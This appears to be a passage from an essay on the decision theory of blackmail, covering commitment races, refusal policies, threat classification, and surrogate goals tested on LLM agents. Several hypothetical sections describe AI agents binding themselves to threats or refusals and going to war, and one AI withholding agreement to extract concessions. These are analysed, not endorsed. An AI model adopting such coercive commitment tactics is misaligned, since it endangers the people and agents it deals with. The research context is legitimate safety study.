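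Two programs that each try to adapt to the other may never reach a decision. Suppose the boss's program runs the mayor's program to see whether she would pay, and hers runs his to see whether he would threaten a mayor who refuses. The copy of her program inside his starts another copy of his, which starts another copy of hers, and so on without end.

Armstrong's programs avoid infinite loops because the Baron gives the simulated Countess a tactic to respond to, so she doesn't need to simulate him. Armstrong first used such loops to argue that two agents couldn't both hold the superior position, but later replaced the argument because it applied only to certain naive programs. A less naive program can stop simulating after a set number of steps. It then needs a rule for what to do, and if it falls back on a fixed action, the other program may have to adapt.

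Yudkowsky remarked that a Baron stuck in a loop "is not really the Countess's problem". That is true if the Baron has to finish calculating before he can send a letter, since he never sends one and both get 0. But if his fallback is to send the letter, he will threaten her when his time runs out.

### Commitment races

If an agent gains by refusing to adapt to the other side's choices, both sides have a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anybody who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. If both throw away their wheels before either has seen the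 other do so, they crash.

Who commits "first" depends on whether one side learns about the other's policy before fixing its own, not necessarily on clock time. Kokotajlo imagines each agent on its own timeline, giving way to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. When a commenter on Armstrong's post wrote that whoever commits first wins, another replied that "first" has no meaning for a program, because its code determines all along what it will do.

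An agent can also learn about a commitment just by thinking. If the mayor reasons that a man like the boss has probably bound himself, she already has grounds to pay, even if he never sends a video. So she might make her vow before she thinks about him further. The boss has the same incentive to stop thinking about her. As Kokotajlo says, this pushes agents to commit sooner than they otherwise should, when they know less about what they are committing to.

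His example involves two artificial intelligences that each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, each finds that the other is demanding too much, and they end up at war, although neither set out to extort anything. A commitment to refuse can be as dangerous as a threat if the two sides disagree about what they are entitled to refuse.

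People are partly protected from commitment races because they are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo had a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't do it. *Precommitments* (2026) also stresses that humans can't commit absolutely, and that others can read our intentions only in part. It still mentions commitment races as perhaps the most dangerous thing that the power to commit makes possible. Kokotajlo worries more about artificial agents because they might be able to commit just by changing their code. He is not certain that this is a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

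### Does anything favour the refuser?

One participant in the discussion of the mayor argued that the two sides' positions are perfectly symmetrical, in which case there would be no more reason to expect blackmailers to give way to refusers than the reverse. If each party is described only as a program that outputs 0 or 1, the description doesn't identify which program is the blackmailer. Any proof that a mayor can protect herself by committing could then be turned into a proof that a boss can protect his business in the same way.

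The word "blackmail" therefore can't settle who should give way. The two parties' payoffs differ, as do the numbers of people on each side, and these differences might still settle it.

Targets could deter threats by agreeing to refuse together. If 96 mayors out of 100 refuse whatever happens, a boss who threatens all of them collects 80 from the four who pay and loses 96 on the others, so he does better to leave them all alone. If only 95 refuse, he makes a profit of 5. But coordination is hard when one refuser may lose 100 to protect the rest, and any mayor could join the agreement in public and pay in private. Bosses can coordinate too, and a syndicate that punished members for backing down would make all their threats more believable.

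Another argument for refusal is that it avoids waste, since nobody carries out a threat if every target refuses and every threatener knows it. In the mayor's game, though, the other equilibrium also avoids the only wasteful outcome, (-1, -100), because the mayor pays and the threat isn't carried out.

A distinction in DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) explains why this argument is weaker than it looks. In some problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the parties agree on an outcome they would both prefer and only have to find a way to reach it. Two programs can reach it if each cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own. In a bargaining problem, the parties want different outcomes even after they have ruled out the wasteful ones. The mayor and the boss have a bargaining problem, so greater skill at avoiding waste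 might lead them to either equilibrium.

The payoffs leave out some waste that would count against the boss, such as the work of collecting secrets and the damage when he misjudges a mayor. This waste is a good reason for a society to prefer refusal, but it influences the boss only to the extent that he bears it himself.

The philosopher Derek Parfit also discussed people who always carry out their threats and people who always ignore them. According to a commenter on Armstrong's post, Parfit favoured ignoring threats in a world where everyone can see everyone else's dispositions. That is good advice if the people making threats look at their target's disposition and respond to it, but whether they would is disputed.

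Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents would not get into commitment races. He argues that refusing unfair demands some of the time, as his method does, works just as well against someone who committed earlier. DiGiovanni replies that this policy solves the whole problem only if we assume either that nearly all capable agents will adopt it or that the other side will choose its best response to it. He doubts the first assumption because agents may reason in different ways and have met different opponents. He doubts the second because you are refusing to adapt to the other side so that it can't exploit you, and it may refuse to adapt to you for the same reason.

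The difficulty remains if agents follow updateless decision theory and choose a policy as if they had not yet learned what the other side will do. If both parties do this, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's choice. Each will be aggressive if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and their initial beliefs about this may differ. A commenter suggested that an agent might read its opponent's code and see that the opponent would reject a high demand. DiGiovanni answered that an agent who has committed to the high demand could instead expect the opponent to read the agent's code and give way.

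He doesn't conclude that refusal is hopeless, because he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He thinks aggressive demands will be unusual, since more kinds of agent will accept fair ones. This seems a stronger argument for refusal than the appeal to waste. A boss who threatens regardless of whether his target will refuse succeeds only against someone who gives in, whereas a mayor who asks only to be left alone clashes only with bosses like him. But even if the argument is right, clashes are only less likely, and a mayor who would lose 100 in one should still worry about a 15% chance of it.

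Agreements to make a clash less destructive can also be hard to reach. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, Friendly and Clippy, could adopt a procedure that leads to a slightly wasteful compromise instead of a fight. Clippy opts out because it is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and it expects Friendly to demand more once a fight is no longer possible. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had opted out, which is hard.

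### Ignorance as an advantage

A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents don't need to hurry to make commitments as long as each avoids looking at the other's. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Each knows that the other is doing the same, so each has a reason to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

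The post also proposes a rule to limit the damage when two demands overlap slightly. Suppose two agents divide a pie and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Their shares start at 50% each, fall to 49%, then 48%, and end at 47%. They lose 6% of the pie over a 2% overlap, which is far better than a war. But the damage grows quickly with the overlap. Two agents who each demanded 60% would end with 20% each.

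Within days, the post carried a note describing a possibly fatal flaw. A boss might bind himself before he has any idea that mayors might make exceptions for bosses like him. A mayor who pays only such bosses does better than one who refuses them too. She also doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become such a boss, since a boss who knows about the exception doesn't qualify for it. But if mayors reason like this, the race starts again and favors whoever understands it least, because bosses will collect 20 if they bind themselves without thinking and nothing if they think first.

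A commenter under *The Blackmail Equation* had already imagined a Countess with a stricter exception. She would pay people who threaten regardless, unless they or anyone else had deliberately made them that way because of such exceptions. This excludes the hypnotised boss, but she has to know how he became so stubborn. A reply to the 2025 post suggested she judge stubborn people by how most of them became stubborn. If most had deliberately bound themselves and hidden the evidence, she should refuse them all, including the few who were born that way. That would discourage people from binding themselves in secret, but only if they consider how she will respond before they do it.

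## Can choosing a policy replace the definition?

A Countess who wants a rule for dealing with stubborn people can work out which rule would leave her best off, without asking whether those people are blackmailers. If she can treat every demand this way, she may not need a definition of blackmail.

### A name for a conclusion

Vladimir Nesov suggested in 2010 that when somebody calls a demand blackmail, their mind has already concluded, by a process they can't inspect, that they shouldn't cooperate. On his hypothesis, the word expresses how that conclusion feels and doesn't describe a kind of situation. He compared it to the feeling that somebody has been rude, which may protect people on the whole without corresponding to any simple property of what the other person did.

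If he is right, "don't respond to blackmail" is nearly empty advice. Someone who follows it must first sort demands into blackmail and trade, and by then they have already decided by intuition which to refuse. This might also explain why every proposed definition gets some cases wrong. An unconscious judgement could take account of reputation, fairness and the risk of further demands together, and no single comparison of payoffs would reproduce it.

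Another participant in the discussion suggested that such a judgement might be about which behaviour the Countess wants to encourage. If she buys the vase, people have a reason to find other things she would like to buy, which she would welcome. Paying for the letters would give them a reason to dig up more secrets about her, which she doesn't want.

Ordinary usage doesn't fit the hypothesis perfectly. People call the Baron a blackmailer even when he has a real tabloid offer and the Countess should buy his letters, and some victims use the word while paying. Part of the word's meaning may be disapproval of the sender. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a practical explanation for this disapproval: most people are worse off in a world where extortion is possible, so they have a reason to condemn it. They accept retaliation because the prospect of it keeps others cooperative. The essay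 gives a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency as a borderline case. The law is technically extortion for a complete egoist, who would not have helped without it, but most people gain from it and regard it as legitimate.

A commenter called Perplexed doubted that the search for a definition was honest. He thought people couldn't find a satisfactory one because they wanted one that implied that resisting blackmail is rational and attempting it is not. He feared that the universe was "not so accomodating".

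This charge is fair against anyone who defines blackmail as a demand one should refuse, but less fair against the cost and default tests, which leave open what the target should do. For example, farmers facing bandits who would attack anyway are worse off than the default if they refuse to pay. The demand is therefore blackmail under the default test, but the farmers should still pay. The test based on the target's gain is closer to what Perplexed had in mind, though it also leaves her free to pay once the letter has arrived.

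Perplexed thought the status quo was easy to define as what happens in the same game when the gaps between moves grow so long that nobody cares about what comes next. The Countess won't pay today to prevent a distant exposure, and the Baron won't write a letter for money in the distant future. The result is silence, as it should be. But a lender in this game wouldn't lend either, since neither promises nor threats influence people who ignore the future. Perplexed saw no reason in game theory to treat a threat that pushes someone below this status quo differently from any other threat.

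### Choosing without the label

An agent can avoid defining blackmail by comparing whole policies. For each policy, the agent estimates what other people would do if they expected that policy, then works out the average result. It picks the policy with the best average.

Suppose the Countess expects to deal with an ordinary Baron, a hateful Baron who would gain 5 by exposing her, and a man selling a vase. If she refuses ordinary Barons, they misjudge her and threaten her anyway 5% of the time, which costs her 5 on average. (The example is invented, but it uses the payoffs from earlier sections.)

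| Policy | Ordinary Baron | Hateful Baron | Vase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | -10 | -10 | 90 | 70 |
| Refuse everything | -5 | -100 | 0 | -105 |
| Refuse only the ordinary Baron | -5 | -10 | 90 | 75 |

She chooses the last policy. The calculation doesn't depend on which of the three men is a blackmailer, but she has to know which Baron has written to her.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat their mechanical blackmail case the same way. To decide whether to pay, the functional decision theorist needs to know only the $1,000 demand, the $1,000,000 harm and the blackmailer's error rate, so her answer doesn't depend on whether the case is called blackmail.

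They also discuss a case that has "blackmail" in its name but contains no threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- she has no termites and will pay;
- she has termites and won't pay.

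Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. A homeowner whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so she pays $990 on average. A homeowner whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when her house has termites, and she pays nothing. Neither policy affects whether the house has termites, so refusing is better.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen. If the homeowner follows it, she pays, because paying would be a sign that her house is sound. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse. The predictor hasn't threatened to harm anybody, so a rule of refusing all blackmail wouldn't cover his letter, but the policy calculation does.

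An agent can also use this method to decide whether to make threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an updateless agent that believes other people's decisions are correlated with its own. Before it knows its role, it is as likely to be the target as the threatener. With the Baron's payoffs, a successful threat moves 10 from one party to the other, so an agent that might be either gains nothing on average. A failed threat leaves the two parties 200 worse off in total. Such an agent would therefore never extort, even when it turns out to have the letters. But a Baron who doesn't think his choice is linked to anyone else's has no reason to follow this argument.

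### After the letter has arrived

A comment under *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* claims that the whole dispute comes down to a trivial calculation. Multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and the agents that do best are the ones that don't give in to blackmail. But the answer depends on which probabilities one uses. These are the average losses in the mechanical blackmail if the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers:

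| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before any letter has come | $1,000 | $900 |
| With the letter in hand | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Both rows are correct. Schwarz thinks someone holding the letter should use the second. He specifies that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so a refuser could receive a letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their agent would not want to switch to causal decision theory while she holds the letter, because an agent that switched whenever a letter came would be a tempting target. This is a good reason not to be such an agent, but it is unlikely to persuade Schwarz, who is asking what to do once the letter has come.

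Another reply is that the target can't be sure she is real. The blackmailer might predict her by running a detailed simulation of her reading the letter, and a simulated target who refuses does prevent the real letter. Suppose the blackmailer simulates 10,000 refusers and then sends letters to 9 of the real ones by mistake. The letter is read 10,009 times, and only 9 of the readers are real. A refuser who can't tell which she is should therefore think her choice will probably decide whether a letter goes out. This reply only works against a blackmailer who simulates people in enough detail for the simulation to wonder whether it is real, not against one who predicts them from gossip and a knowledge of human nature.

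A forum writer suggested a way to accept the refusal without calling it rational. Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance to refuse, so one could resolve today to do whatever it would have been good to bind oneself to do. Someone who later refuses a blackmailer is keeping that resolution, even if paying would then be the rational choice.

This seems to remove much of the disagreement. Schwarz himself thinks it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the best results over its lifetime, and to credit the rule with the blackmail letters the agent would avoid. But a resolution the Countess makes today can't deter a blackmailer who studied her last year and has already posted his letter, unless he foresaw that she would make it.

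Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theorists would always do better, because somebody might punish them for following their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would be unfair, and claim only that their theory does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. The Countess doesn't need one here, because if a gang hates people who refuse on principle and breaks their windows first, she can add the cost of the windows to her table.

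### Boulders on the road

The hardest cases for the policy method involve threateners who make themselves look like forces of nature. Samin's post about giving in some of the time recommended treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player, whatever was inside it. In the comments, he and his critics argued about whether to swerve for a boulder. Samin later explained that by a stone he meant a player whose behaviour is fixed, in a game where everyone knows the payoffs.

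Suppose a driver meets *n* natural boulders. If people know that she swerves for every boulder, they will also roll *m* planted ones at her, because they profit when she swerves. She loses 10 each time she swerves and 100 each time she collides with a boulder; these numbers are not from the discussion. For now, we assume that the planters know her policy and roll boulders at her only if she would swerve for them.

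| Policy | Cost | If *n* = 10 and *m* = 5 | If *n* = 10 and *m* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 10(*n* + *m*) | 150 | 2,100 |
| Never swerve | 100*n* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Swerve only for natural boulders | 10*n* | 100 | 100 |

If she can't tell the boulders apart, she should always swerve as long as there would be fewer than nine planted boulders for every natural one. If she can tell them apart, she saves 10*m* compared with always swerving and 90*n* compared with never swerving. Telling them apart is therefore worth the smaller of those amounts, which is 50 in the first example and 900 in the second. If only one boulder in a thousand would be planted, she has little reason to distinguish them.

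This limits how much effort she should spend on classification, which a definition of blackmail can't do. But she still needs to classify the boulders, and doing it badly can be worse than not trying. Suppose a planted boulder costs 2 to make and earns its maker 10 if she swerves. Making one is profitable if she mistakes more than one planted boulder in five for a natural one. Nobody makes any if she recognises 90% of them, but if she recognises only 70%, the planters keep sending them and she crashes into most of them. With 10 natural boulders and 5 planted ones, she then loses 465 on average, about three times as much as if she always swerved.

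The planters might also misjudge her. If they still send a fraction *f* of their boulders, she loses 100*fm* by refusing to swerve for them, whereas she would lose 10*m* by always swerving for planted boulders. Refusing is therefore better only if *f* is below one in ten, the same threshold as for the Baron.

She has to look beyond a boulder to recognise that someone planted it. One participant said the relevant agent is whoever sent the rock and stands to gain from it. Another gave the example of customer service staff who have no power to settle a complaint and whose job is to send the customer away with nothing. The person on the telephone may be as immovable as a boulder, but the company put him there because customers give up. A customer deciding whether to persist should therefore consider how the company responds to persistent customers.

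So the boulder's origin matters again, but as a question of fact. The driver needs to know whether the boulder would be rolling towards her if drivers like her never swerved for planted boulders. She doesn't need to know what anyone owes her or which outcome is the default. Her question is close to asking what a threatener would have done anyway, and it is just as hard to answer when someone has acquired a spiteful character because spite benefits them.

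### What nobody has formalised

If the blackmailer in the mechanical blackmail predicts perfectly, a target who would refuse never receives a letter. When she decides in advance how to answer one, she has to reason about a situation that her refusal makes impossible.

Nesov had noticed the same difficulty with the default. Once the Baron has written to the Countess, it is impossible that he left her alone, and it is also impossible that the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, will give her $1,000. Nesov asked why she should compare her position with the first outcome and not the second. Someone answered that the Baron would have left her alone if she had committed herself in time, whereas no commitment could have produced the monster. Nesov agreed that the two cases differed, but asked what feature of the problem would let an agent tell them apart.

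Yudkowsky and Soares answer by imagining that the mathematical function behind the decision gives a different output. Schwarz objects that this supposes something mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the Countess's function outputs "pay", she could suppose that it outputs "refuse" and prove both that the Baron sends a letter and that he doesn't. Schwarz asks why she couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses. That is at least possible, and it seems sufficient for a blackmailer who judges people by their character.

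He also asks what should stay fixed when we change one output. Suppose the Countess imagines refusing to pay for the letters. If she must then also imagine refusing the vase, she loses 90 and refusal looks like a mistake. If she may keep buying the vase, she needs a reason to treat the two decisions separately. She could point out that the people who predict her treat them separately, which is a better reason than the more obvious one, that the first is blackmail and the second is trade. A Baron who knows that she buys vases but never pays for silence will leave her alone. If he thinks that anybody who buys vases will also pay for silence, her policy won't protect her, even if she clearly distinguishes the two decisions herself.

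It is also unclear whose decisions should count as outputs of the same function. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory implied that he should not have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. According to Schwarz, he should therefore have children under the theory, though nothing he does can affect his father. The commenter who thought the dispute was trivial accepted this conclusion.

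*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes part of this more precise by describing causal, evidential and functional decision theory as different operations on a graph of the problem. But somebody has to decide which predictions in the graph depend on the agent's decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main open question for their theory is whether we can discover such dependencies from observation and experiment.

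The results that Samin described don't yet follow from a general theory either. His post relied on "logical decision theory", a name for the family that includes functional and updateless decision theory. A commenter asked whether he could state a version that would let one derive his outcomes mathematically. Another recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem at a party about a year earlier. Once somebody has supplied a fair result, the limits on how often to give in follow from the payoffs. But there is no proof yet that agents of this kind would adopt those limits and that threateners would respond by leaving those agents alone. Such a proof would also have to settle the dispute over whether targets and threateners are in symmetrical positions.

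### Machines that need to recognise threats

Some proposals for artificial agents need a label, though a narrower one than "blackmail". In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposed giving an agent an extra goal that its owner doesn't really care about, in the hope that threateners will target that goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's 2017 post introduced the name "surrogate goals".

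Suppose the Countess has a machine answer her letters, and it is programmed to treat the Baron burning 100 of his own money as being as bad as exposure. He can now threaten to burn the money instead of revealing the affair. He would lose 100 either way, and the new threat is just as likely to get him his 10. If the machine refuses and he burns the money, the Countess loses nothing. If it pays, she loses 10 as before. The method therefore makes failed threats less harmful but doesn't help her resist them. Oesterheld and Conitzer later defined a broader class of such arrangements, called safe Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off however the bargaining turns out.

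The Baron has to believe that the machine really cares about the money. If both threats work equally well, he has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so the owner might make the machine slightly less willing to pay to prevent exposure. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes it harder to choose a suitable surrogate.

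Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested the idea on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertisements, and a matching threat to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both. Their most reliable method overall had three steps, each in a separate conversation:

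1. Decide whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. Respond to the rewritten version, without any mention of surrogate goals.

The three-step method worked much better than instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal. Training a model on examples matched the responses about equally well but had more side effects. The researchers measured these on 1,216 other scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, including some where a bush fire was "threatening" a house. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

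The detection step only had to spot threats to burn money. It didn't have to distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining, because the model was supposed to respond as it would have anyway. The experiments also used older models, from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had results.

In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign. The researchers suspect that the models' training text contained few such threats, and that when people in it threatened something apparently harmless, they usually had reason to think the target would mind.
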